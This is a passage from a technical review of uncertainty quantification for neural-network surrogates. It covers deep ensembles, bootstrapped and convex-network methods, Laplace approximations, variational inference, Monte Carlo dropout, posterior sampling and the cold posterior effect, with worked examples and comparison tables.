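1. Build a network with two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and train it on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood.
2. Train $M$ such networks on the whole dataset, each from its own seed. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
3. Average the means, and add the average predicted variance to the variance between the means.

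The original paper also describes an optional extra, adversarial training, which smooths the predictions by adding slightly altered inputs that raise the loss. In symbols, the ensemble predicts

$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m(x), \qquad \sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\big)^2.$$

The average of the predicted variances serves as the aleatoric estimate, and the variance between the means as the epistemic one. Suppose three networks, trained on laboratory measurements, predict the temperature at a new setting:

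| | Mean (degrees) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 848 | 3 |
| Network 2 | 851 | 4 |
| Network 3 | 857 | 5 |
| Ensemble | 852 | 4 + 14 = 18 |

The 14 is the average of $4^2$, $1^2$ and $5^2$, the squared distances from 852. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ degrees, and a Gaussian with that width gives a 90% interval from 845 to 859.

A common shortcut is to train on squared error and use only the variance between the members' predictions, which would leave out the 4 in this example. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this on 20 points from $y = x^3$ with noise of standard deviation 3, and got worse error bars than when the networks also learned the noise variance.

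Three members are too few to measure a variance well. If the predictions of $M$ members are Gaussian, the relative standard error of the variance estimate is $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$, which is 100% for three members, 71% for five and 47% for ten. Dividing by $M$ instead of $M-1$ also makes the estimate too low on average, by a third when $M = 3$. Guth, Mojahed and Sapsis (2024), in *Quality measures for the evaluation of machine learning architectures*, tested how quickly the estimate stabilizes as members are added, using a surrogate for the bending loads on a ship in heavy seas. The surrogate had ten inputs and 2,000 training runs. The estimate improved a good deal between two members and three, and noticeably up to about ten, and they chose to use eight.

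### What the spread between seeds measures

A trained network's prediction $f_{D,\gamma}(x)$ depends on the dataset $D$ and the seed $\gamma$. Its variance over both splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{D,\gamma}(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(f \mid D)\big]}_{\text{procedural}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[f \mid D]\big)}_{\text{data}}.$$

Jiménez and colleagues show that because the members of a deep ensemble all share one dataset, their spread converges to $\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(f \mid D)$ as the ensemble grows, which does not include the data part. In the extreme case of ridge regression, every seed gives the same fit, so an ensemble would give an epistemic uncertainty of zero even with five noisy observations.

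The ensemble's prediction is an average, however, and averaging reduces the procedural part. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* gives the variance of the averaged prediction as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu_*) = \text{data part} + \frac{\text{procedural part}}{M}.$$

A larger ensemble is therefore a better predictor, but its error bar does not shrink to match, because the spread between members still estimates the whole procedural part. The error bar can be too narrow or too wide. With five members and no bias:

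| Data variance | Procedural variance | Actual standard deviation of the average | Standard deviation between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.7 | 3 |

Jiménez and colleagues measured the shortfall on the one-dimensional problem described earlier, where they could generate unlimited datasets. They drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. With 100 observations per dataset, the variance over all 200 networks averaged 0.041, compared with 0.007 for an ordinary deep ensemble. With 500 observations, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004. They attribute the shortfall to the data part of the variance, which the ensemble omits. But they also found that the procedural part was larger than the data part at almost every input, so the omission probably does not explain the whole shortfall.

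Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the uncertainty due to resampling the data with the uncertainty due to seeds on four classification tasks, using an entropy-based measure in place of the variance. The data part was 11% of the seed part on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs), 30% on ImageNet (1.28 million photographs), 37% on a set of news articles, and 66% on a set of 900 skin-lesion images. The ensemble's estimate was between 84% and 98% of the seed part and ranked the test examples in nearly the same order. They infer that enlarging the ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would.

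That advice suits large, clean datasets better than small, noisy ones. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, ran a similar comparison for regression on a protein dataset with simulated noise. Below 5,000 training points, noise in the outputs caused more of the variance than the seeds did, and it still mattered with far more data. For an engineer with a few hundred laboratory measurements, output noise is likely to matter more than the seeds.

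### Adding the effect of the data

The bootstrap from the previous section can estimate the data part, but each resampled dataset leaves out some of the original examples. With $N$ examples, any given one appears in a resample with probability

$$1 - (1 - 1/N)^N \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.632,$$

so each network trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse and used the full dataset instead. In Sluijterman's tests, bootstrapped networks often had errors about 20% larger. Yet *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, describes a comparison of six ways to build ensembles for river and water forecasts, by Willard and Varadharajan (2025). Varying the input data and combining different kinds of model improved both the accuracy and the error bars. Jain and Bates avoid the loss of data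 by giving every example a random weight, so that no example drops out entirely.

Separating the data part from the procedural part requires training many networks. If every refit uses a new seed, the spread across refits contains both parts. Isolating the data part requires training several networks on each resampled dataset and averaging them before comparing datasets. For CIFAR-10, Jain and Bates trained 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted datasets and another 25 on the original, 650 in all.

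Non-convexity also makes the spread of the bootstrap predictions depend on where each refit starts, as the sine model from the previous section shows. The functions with $w = 1$ and $w = 1 + 2\pi$ agree at every measured input, so the training loss has a minimum near each of these weights for every bootstrap dataset. Suppose each refit starts at a random weight between 0 and 10, and we discard the runs with a high training loss. About half the remaining fits end near each good weight, and the predictions at $x = 0.5$ have a standard deviation of about 0.48. If each refit on the same data instead starts from the previous solution (a warm start), all of them stay in the minimum that the original run found, and the standard deviation falls to a few thousandths.

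*Neural Bootstrapper* (2020) mentions a proof that the ordinary bootstrap is consistent for one-layer networks, meaning that its spread approaches the true spread as the data grow. The proof requires strong regularity conditions.

Sluijterman and colleagues use warm starts deliberately. Their method, Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles, refits each network to a copy of the data with fresh noise:

1. Train $M$ networks as usual, and save each one's weights 70% of the way through training.
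2. For each network, keep all the inputs but replace the outputs with new draws from $\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_m(x), \sigma_m^2(x)\big)$, the network's own predictive distribution.
3. Go back to the saved weights and repeat the last 30% of training on the new outputs, which gives a second prediction $\tilde\mu_m(x)$.
4. Take the average of $(\tilde\mu_m - \mu_m)^2$ as the data part $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{data}}$, and the variance between the original members as the procedural part $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{proc}}$.

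The confidence interval for the true function is then

$$\mu_*(x) \pm t\,\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{data}}(x) + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{proc}}(x)/M},$$

where $t$ comes from a $t$ distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. A warm start keeps each network in the same, slightly deformed minimum, so the change in its prediction reflects the new noise alone. The variation between minima enters separately, through the original ensemble. Every network also sees every input, and the extra training costs 30% of the original.

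They tested the method on eight simulations based on standard regression datasets and used a random forest as the true function so that they could check coverage. For each test input, they counted how many of 100 simulated datasets gave an 80% interval that contained the true value. On the simulation based on concrete strength, the root-mean-square gap between actual and nominal coverage was 16 percentage points for their method, 29 for an ordinary ensemble and 57 for the plain bootstrap. Their confidence intervals were better than the ordinary ensemble's on seven of the eight simulations. In a separate check on four datasets, the sum of the two estimated parts was within 5% of the true variance on three and 22% too high on the fourth.

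A theorem guarantees at least the stated coverage, but it assumes that the networks' errors are Gaussian and average out to zero. At some test inputs the errors did not average out to zero, because all the networks were wrong in the same direction. Retraining cannot reveal an error that every network shares. The new outputs also depend on the network's noise estimate, which can be inflated by errors in the mean.

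### Bootstrapping a convex network

Du and colleagues remove the separate minima altogether. They start from an image classifier with one layer of convolution filters. A filter is a small set of weights $w_j$ that the network applies to every patch $z_p(x)$ of the image. With $r$ filters, output weights $\alpha_{jp}$ and a linear activation, the classification score is

$$f(x) = \sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\alpha_{jp}\,w_j^\top z_p(x) = \sum_{p=1}^{P}A_p^\top z_p(x), \qquad A_p = \sum_{j=1}^{r}\alpha_{jp}\,w_j.$$

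Training is non-convex because the model multiplies $\alpha$ by $w$, just as the two-weight model $f(x) = abx$ multiplies $a$ by $b$. The product disappears when the matrix $A = [A_1, \dots, A_P]$ is trained directly, and the usual classification loss is convex in $A$.

One difficulty remains. Because all the patches share $r$ filters, $A$ has rank at most $r$, and a limit on rank is not convex. The matrices

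$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

both have rank one, but their average has rank two. The convex relaxation, which Zhang, Liang and Wainwright introduced in 2017, limits the nuclear norm instead. This is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it equals 1 for both matrices and for their average. Training then solves

$$\min_{\lVert A\rVert_* \le C}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

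Every local minimum of this problem is global, so a warm start changes only the training time. The algorithm of Du and colleagues trains once on the full dataset. It then draws a bootstrap dataset, retrains from the previous solution, and records the predicted class probabilities for each test image, repeating this $B$ times. The percentiles of the recorded probabilities give the interval. Warm starts cut the number of training iterations about tenfold.

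Two theorems support the procedure, for a slightly modified objective in which a smoothed nuclear norm appears as a penalty. Let $f_\lambda$ be the function with the lowest expected penalised loss, $\hat f$ the fit to the data and $\hat f_b$ a bootstrap refit. By the first theorem, for any input $x$,

$$\sup_z\Big|P\big[\hat f_b(x) - \hat f(x) \le z \mid \text{data}\big] - P\big[\hat f(x) - f_\lambda(x) \le z\big]\Big| \to 0$$

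in probability as the data grow. The bootstrap therefore reproduces the sampling distribution around $f_\lambda$, which may still differ from the truth. The second theorem closes that gap under two assumptions: some function classifies every example perfectly, and a network of this type, with linear activations and finitely many filters, can represent that function. The perfect-classification assumption excludes aleatoric uncertainty. A handwritten digit that could be a 3 or an 8 already violates it.

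The experiments compare 100 bootstrap refits of the convex network with an ensemble of 20 ordinary networks and with 100 bootstrap refits of an ordinary network. Each test set has 1,000 images. A log-likelihood closer to zero is better, and the number in brackets is the average length of the 95% interval for the class probabilities.

| Dataset | Convex bootstrap | Ensemble | Ordinary bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
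| Handwritten digits | −3.1 (0.001) | −5.2 (0.005) | −6.9 (0.002) |
| Blurred digits | −8.8 (0.007) | −10.3 (0.030) | −7.8 (0.006) |
| Cats and dogs | −222.7 (0.065) | −239.7 (0.129) | −334.8 (0.072) |
| Clothing | −355.5 (0.072) | −363.2 (0.116) | −458.1 (0.105) |

The advantage over the ensemble is smaller than it looks, because on the clothing images these totals correspond to a typical probability for the correct class of 70.1% against 69.5%. Features from a network pre-trained on handwritten digits also helped the convex network there, while the other methods used a small network without them. More seriously, Du and colleagues treat shorter intervals as better and never test coverage. An overconfident method would also produce short intervals, so the table shows that the convex network predicts well and varies little, but not that its intervals have correct coverage.

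The repair also gives up much of what makes networks useful. The theorems cover linear activations, and a kernel can extend them to certain smooth activations if the user has a second, independent dataset and limits the number of features. They do not cover the ordinary ReLU. For deeper models, the method passes images through a pre-trained network and makes only the last stage convex. The guarantee then requires that the pre-training used none of the user's data, and the intervals leave out any uncertainty about the pre-trained weights. If no such network is available, Du and colleagues suggest training one on the user's own data and then on unrelated images until it has forgotten the original task. This worked well in their tests but has no proof.

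### Are ensembles approximately Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian method. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one function in the model family is true and gradually selects it as data arrive, whereas an ensemble combines functions and may do better when none of them is true. Others see deep ensembles as an approximation to the Bayesian average. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argued that the ensemble members land in different modes of the posterior, so averaging them approximates the predictive integral better than a careful treatment of one mode. Wild and colleagues (2023) later made the connection more rigorous.

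An ensemble that finds every mode can still differ from the Bayesian average, because it weights modes by how often training reaches them rather than by their posterior probability. In the sine example, the two weightings happen to coincide under a flat prior. Under a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation 3, which favours small weights, the posterior puts about 95% of its probability near $w = 1$, but networks that start uniformly between 0 and 10 still divide evenly between the two good minima.

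The starting weights can matter even when there is only one connected set of solutions. Young analyses linear models that fit their data exactly and have more weights than observations. If the starting weights are Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance between members at a new input $x_*$ is

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x_*\rVert^2,$$

where $P_N$ keeps only the directions about which the data contain no information. Take the straight line $f(x) = ax + b$ from the previous section, fitted to a single observation at $x = 1$. At $x = 3$ the formula gives $2\alpha^2$. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation $\tau$ on $a$ and $b$, and no noise, the exact posterior variance is $2\tau^2$. The ensemble is exactly Bayesian if $\alpha = \tau$, and its standard deviation is ten times too small if $\alpha = \tau/10$. Engineers usually choose the starting scale to make training stable,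 so nothing ensures that it matches their prior beliefs.

As Gillis and Trappenberg describe it, Pearce and colleagues (2020) address this by drawing a separate set of weights from the prior for each member and penalising the member for moving away from it, which approximates sampling from the posterior. Standard deep ensembles do not do this, and *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) finds that the variance between very flexible models differs from established Bayesian and frequentist measures of uncertainty.

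Jain and Bates offer a limited defence. They prove that a bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty as the data grow, and their experiments show that differences between random seeds account for most of that estimate. But the proof assumes a correct model with identifiable weights, and they concede that both assumptions look doubtful for deep networks. The Bayesian reading gives good reason to expect several modes to be better than one, but it does not establish that a deep ensemble's error bar is the right size. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that none of the usual explanations establishes this.

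### What the extra training buys

In practice, deep ensembles improve results, but by varying amounts. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the de facto gold standard because ensembles beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs in several independent benchmarks. They also cite a 2021 study by Rahaman and Thiery in which the advantage narrowed once the individual networks had been calibrated. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found that ensembles outperformed single networks at forecasting El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. For networks that process graphs, such as molecules or road maps, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) argues that researchers have largely assumed the benefit and seldom compare ensembles with simpler baselines.

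An ensemble of $M$ networks requires $M$ times the storage of one network and $M$ times the computation for training and prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), for example, needed ten complete training runs to put error bars on one surrogate for a car's bumper beam. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. Guth and colleagues note that this burden is greatest in active learning, where an engineer retrains the surrogate after every new batch of simulations. With eight members and 50 batches, the engineer would need 400 training runs.

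Several methods reduce computation by letting ensemble members share most of their weights. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists batch, masked and packed ensembles, whose designers aimed for comparable uncertainty estimates with much less computation. But sharing weights can make the members too similar to give useful uncertainty estimates. BatchEnsemble gives each member only two small vectors per layer, which rescale a common weight matrix. Gillis and Trappenberg report a 2026 finding by Zamyatin and colleagues that its members compute nearly the same function. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* instead removes the training noise with one auxiliary network.

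Disagreement between ensemble members can also vanish when each is trained separately. If each member is the average of $K$ networks, the variance between members falls by a factor of $K$, while the effect of limited data stays the same. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) demonstrates this with random forests and argues that a large network can behave like an ensemble internally, which would make several large networks agree more than they should. Young proves a similar result for networks trained across many datasets to output the predictive distribution directly. As training succeeds, every member converges to the same correct distribution, so the ensemble's epistemic estimate goes to zero however uncertain that distribution is. In Young's experiments, the estimate fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty did not change.

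## Can a probability distribution over the weights be computed?

Bayesian inference averages predictions over all possible weights instead of searching for one best set, so in principle it needs no optimiser. A network that predicts with this average is called a Bayesian neural network, an idea that MacKay and Neal developed in the 1990s. But nobody can compute the average exactly for a network of useful size, and most approximations use an optimiser.

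### Why the integral has no formula

In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the log posterior is a quadratic function of the weights. The posterior is then a Gaussian, and every integral over it has a closed form. A network's output depends on its weights non-linearly, so its log posterior is not quadratic, and the constant that normalises the posterior,

$$p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

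has no formula. Drawing weights from the prior and keeping the good ones does not work either. In the one-weight sine example, about 0.5% of prior draws land within two standard deviations of either mode. If the data constrained each of a hundred weights that tightly, the fraction would be $0.005^{100}$, or about $10^{-230}$.

The rest would be easy if someone could supply $S$ draws $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$ from the posterior, because

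$$p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta_s),$$

and for independent draws the error of this average falls as $1/\sqrt{S}$ however many weights there are. So the whole difficulty lies in getting the draws. One can replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, or build a random walk that visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability.

### A Gaussian at one mode

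The Laplace approximation takes the first route and starts from a trained network. Let $U$ be the negative log posterior without its constant:

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

This is the usual regularised training loss divided by $2\sigma^2$, with $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $\tau^2$ the prior variance of each weight. At a minimum $\hat\theta$ the gradient is zero, so a second-order expansion leaves only a constant and a quadratic term:

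$$U(\theta) \approx U(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top A\,(\theta-\hat\theta), \qquad A = \nabla^2 U(\hat\theta).$$

The matrix $A$ of second derivatives is the Hessian. Since the posterior is proportional to $e^{-U}$, it is approximately $\mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, A^{-1})$.

Differentiating $U$ twice gives

$$A = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[J(x_i)^\top J(x_i) - \big(y_i - f_{\hat\theta}(x_i)\big)\nabla^2 f_{\hat\theta}(x_i)\Big] + \frac{1}{\tau^2}I,$$

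where $J(x)$ is the row of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. The second term in the bracket is expensive, and away from an exact minimum it can make the curvature negative in some directions, in which case $A^{-1}$ is not a valid covariance. The generalised Gauss-Newton approximation simply drops it. That does little harm when the residuals are small, and it is exact for the linearised network

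$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J(x)(\theta - \hat\theta).$$

The linearised network also gives the error bar directly:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x_*)\mid\mathcal{D}\big) \approx J(x_*)\,A^{-1}J(x_*)^\top.$$

Adding $\sigma^2$ gives the variance of a new observation. This is the linear-regression formula with $J(x)$ in place of the inputs.

In the sine example the formula returns the standard deviation of 0.003 at whichever mode training happened to find, with no trace of the other. An obvious repair is to place a Gaussian at every mode. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, analyse the mixture

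$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k\,\mathcal{N}\big(\hat\theta_k, A_k^{-1}\big), \qquad c_k \propto e^{-U(\hat\theta_k)}\det(A_k)^{-1/2},$$

in which higher and broader modes count for more. The two sine modes have equal height and curvature under the flat prior, so each gets weight 1/2, and the standard deviation at $x = 0.5$ becomes 0.479, the correct value.

Egéa and colleagues prove that the mixture approaches the posterior at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ measures how concentrated the posterior is. Their proof requires finitely many minima, all known, with curvature of at least some positive constant in every direction. Networks with redundant neurons don't meet these conditions, because the redundancy creates surfaces of equally good weights. Grünefeld and colleagues describe the typical Hessian of a deep network as having a few large eigenvalues and very many close to zero.

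Cost is the other obstacle. For a million weights $A$ has $10^{12}$ entries, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Some versions keep only the diagonal. The last-layer version freezes every layer except the last, so that the network becomes $f(x) = w^\top\varphi(x)$ with fixed features $\varphi(x)$. That is linear regression again, and the posterior for $w$ is exactly Gaussian:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x_*)\mid\mathcal{D}\big) = \varphi(x_*)^\top\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i}\varphi(x_i)\varphi(x_i)^\top + \frac{1}{\tau^2}I\Big)^{-1}\varphi(x_*).$$

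With 100 neurons in the last hidden layer, the matrix is only 100 by 100, which is why surrogates such as DeepGaLA use this version. But the formula treats the features as known. Training with another random seed would have produced different features, and the error bar doesn't include that variation.

Grünefeld and colleagues compared Laplace estimates with reference results from sampling on small synthetic problems. The correlation was 0.93 for non-linear regression, but the rank correlation was only 0.46 on a classification problem with ring-shaped classes. The 0.93 correlation shows that the method identifies the more uncertain inputs, but not that its estimates are the right size, because estimates a hundred times too small everywhere would have the same correlation.

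### Keeping a handful of directions

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, avoid the large matrix by keeping only the $d$ directions in weight space with the highest curvature. An iterative algorithm finds them without ever storing the matrix. If $\lambda_j$ is the curvature of the mean loss along direction $j$, the posterior variance in that direction is

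$$s_j^2 = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_j + 1/\tau^2}.$$

$\beta$ sets how heavily the data count. Bayes' rule requires $\beta = N/\sigma^2$. Edeling and Coveney propose $\beta = 1/\sigma^2$, which uses the average loss instead of the sum. They then raise $d$ until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of the held-out data, stopping at 50 directions on the concrete dataset.

| Task | Weights | Directions under Bayes' rule | Directions under the new scaling |
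|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two sines, 50 points | 2,701 | 31 | 2 |
| Sum of two sines, 1,000 points | 2,701 | 43 | 2 |
| Concrete strength, about 930 mixtures | about 1 million | more than 50 (60% coverage at 50) | 3 |

The new scaling is clearly cheaper, but I think the coverage test is tilted in its favour.

The intervals include only the variation that comes from the weights, but they are tested against noisy observations. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the data determine the function to within a standard deviation of 0.02, a correct 90% interval for the function extends 0.033 either side, and only about a quarter of new observations fall inside it. Adding the noise variance, as the predictive distribution does, restores 90% coverage. The new scaling instead keeps the weight uncertainty large, so $s_j^2$ no longer shrinks as $N$ grows. The resulting total error bar may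 still be usable, but an engineer cannot tell from it whether more data would help.

Larger weight perturbations can also degrade a model's output. Edeling and Coveney applied both scalings to a network with 1.6 million weights that generates molecules as strings of characters. The unperturbed network produced 8,692 chemically valid strings out of 10,000. With three directions, it produced 4,435 under the new scaling and 8,732 under the standard scaling.

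### Fitting a distribution by optimisation

Variational inference picks a family of simple distributions $q(\theta)$ and searches for the member closest to the posterior. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. The method rests on an identity:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\theta)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\big).$$

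The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the lower bound reduces the distance to the posterior. The bound involves only the likelihood and the prior, both easy to evaluate.

The mean-field version gives each weight its own independent Gaussian with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$. Bayes by Backprop, a standard algorithm from 2015, draws $\theta_j = \mu_j + s_j\varepsilon_j$ with random $\varepsilon_j$ at each step and adjusts $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ by SGD. This doubles the number of trained values. The bound is still non-convex for a network, and the result still depends on the seed. The divergence heavily penalises a $q$ that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, so a single Gaussian usually fits only one mode.

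For that reason textbooks describe variational inference as overconfident. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show that this is only half true. Take the model $y = \theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$ plus noise, with a prior variance of 1 on each weight, and suppose that $x_1 = x_2$ in every training example. The data then determine the sum $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ but carry no information about the difference. With $\sum x_1^2/\sigma^2 = 100$, the standard deviations are:

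| | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Prediction at (1, 1), like the training data | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Prediction at (1, −1), unlike the training data | 1.41 | 0.14 |

In the exact posterior the two weights are strongly correlated, which independent Gaussians cannot represent. The mean-field error bar is too wide where there are data and ten times too narrow where there are none. Odgers and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with this type of prior, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is at least as large as the exact variance. In a version with 1,024 inputs, the mean-field prediction was almost indistinguishable from the prior. Their evidence for actual networks is preliminary. When they fitted two networks to the same sine-shaped data, the one with 512 neurons per layer had much wider intervals than the one with 16.

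Hinds, Koermer and Geyer (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested these approximations on networks that estimate the chemical composition of rocks from the light that the Curiosity rover's laser produces on Mars. They trained the networks on only 375 laboratory samples. Last-layer Laplace, mean-field inference and a deep ensemble all reached 95% coverage for most of the nine oxides, but the first two fell well short for potassium oxide. The ensemble was also the most accurate on average, and they judged its epistemic estimates the most useful on spectra from Mars, although the true composition there is generally unknown. To build the ensemble, they trained 30 networks and kept 11, discarding those stuck in minima so poor that the network predicted a constant.

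### Leaving dropout switched on

Dropout switches off each neuron with a fixed probability at every training step. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout on during prediction, runs the network many times on the same input, and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Under specific assumptions, this is a restricted form of variational inference. The method became very popular because it needs only one training run.

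Its spread need not shrink as data accumulate, a point that Osband raised the same year. A linear example shows why. Let 100 neurons each output $w_kx$, keep each one with probability $p = 0.9$, and divide the sum by 0.9 to compensate for the missing neurons. Averaged over the random choices, the squared error on one example is

$$\big(y - Wx\big)^2 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,x^2\sum_{k=1}^{100}w_k^2, \qquad W = \sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k.$$

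Training therefore divides the slope equally among the neurons. If the true slope is 4, the dropout predictions at $x = 1$ have a standard deviation of about 0.13. If all the measurements are at $x = 1$ with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the prior is very broad, the exact posterior standard deviation is 0.01 after 100 measurements and 0.0001 after a million. The dropout standard deviation is 0.13 in both cases, because it depends on the dropout rate, the number of neurons and the slope, but not on the amount of data. One can tune the dropout rate on held-out data, but then the tuning determines the size of the error bar, not the Bayesian argument.

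### Sampling from the posterior itself

Markov chain Monte Carlo builds a random walk through weight space that, in the long run, spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The classical choice for networks is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains with a physical analogy. The weights are the position of a ball rolling without friction over a landscape whose height represents the potential energy $U(\theta)$.

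1. Draw a random momentum $r$ from a standard Gaussian.
2. Follow the ball for many small steps, using the gradient of $U$. Exact motion would conserve the total energy $H = U(\theta) + \tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$.
3. Accept the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise stay at the old weights. This corrects for numerical error in the second step.

Each small step needs a gradient over the whole dataset. In 2021, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran this algorithm on modern image classifiers using 512 of Google's TPU processors (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*). Drawing a single sample of the weights took tens of thousands of passes through the training data. The sampled networks predicted better than ordinarily trained networks and deep ensembles on standard test images, but did surprisingly badly on corrupted ones.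 Gillis and Trappenberg treat the result as a reference posterior, and note that approximations that need less computation often differ from it substantially.

That much computation is impractical for fitting a surrogate, so later work has concentrated on reducing it. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, from 2011, adds random noise of a calibrated size to SGD, which turns the optimiser into an approximate sampler. However, small batches add noise of their own. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, study a newer sampler that moves at constant total energy. They prove that batch noise leaves the sampler's long-run distribution correct if the noise is equally strong in all directions, and distorts it otherwise. To correct for this, they rescale each weight to even out the noise and reject steps with unusually large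 energy errors. Some bias remains because the rescaling treats each weight separately.

The scale has grown quickly. Most experiments in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) used networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, which is about 700 weights for a problem with five inputs. A year later Sommer and colleagues sampled networks with 11 and 22 million weights. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, collect these and other results:

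| Model | Sampled weights | Measure | Without sampling | With sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ResNet-18) | 11.2 million | Accuracy | 90% (deep ensemble) | 91% |
| Image classifier (vision transformer) | 22 million | Accuracy | 77% (deep ensemble) | 77% |
| Image classifier (wide convolutional network) | 73 million | NLL, lower is better | 0.56 (averaged weights) | 0.31 |
| Language model (Llama 3) | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar text, 1 is perfect | 0.80 (one network) | 0.95 |

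The gains over deep ensembles are mainly in the predicted probabilities. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct class rose from 74% to 77% for the first model and from 37% to 46% for the second. An older sampler did equally well on the first model. The other two comparisons use weaker baselines, and the language model's loss on English text got slightly worse, from 4.20 to 4.40.

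Sommer and Rügamer advocate sampling and argue that its reputation for slowness is out of date. Given a good starting point from training, sampling now takes about as long as the training did, where it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. On a small regression problem about aircraft wing noise, a deep ensemble needed 35 networks to match one sampling chain, and it took longer. The main drawback is now prediction, because every stored draw needs its own pass through the network. A prediction can therefore take up to 1,000 times as much computation as one from a single network. That could cancel much of the benefit of a surrogate, whose purpose is speed.

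The starting points also matter because these samplers begin at networks that SGD has already trained, and each chain mostly explores the neighbourhood of its own start. If the chains do not cross between modes, the number of draws from each mode reflects how often SGD ended there, as in a deep ensemble. Sommer and Rügamer accept that no one can guarantee convergence for large networks with realistic computing resources. Sampling carefully describes the uncertainty around each solution, but the seed still influences which solutions it covers.

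### Cold posteriors

If the model is right and the inference exact, the posterior should give the best predictions on average. Bayesian networks have often done better with a sharper distribution,

$$p_T(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto \big[p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T},$$

at a temperature $T$ below 1. For a Gaussian posterior, this multiplies every variance by $T$. Wenzel and colleagues drew wide attention to this cold posterior effect in 2020. *Priors Matter* (2025) found it in reinforcement learning as well, where agents playing simple video games scored higher at lower temperatures. The effect is awkward for uncertainty quantification, because it suggests that people get better predictions by deliberately understating their uncertainty.

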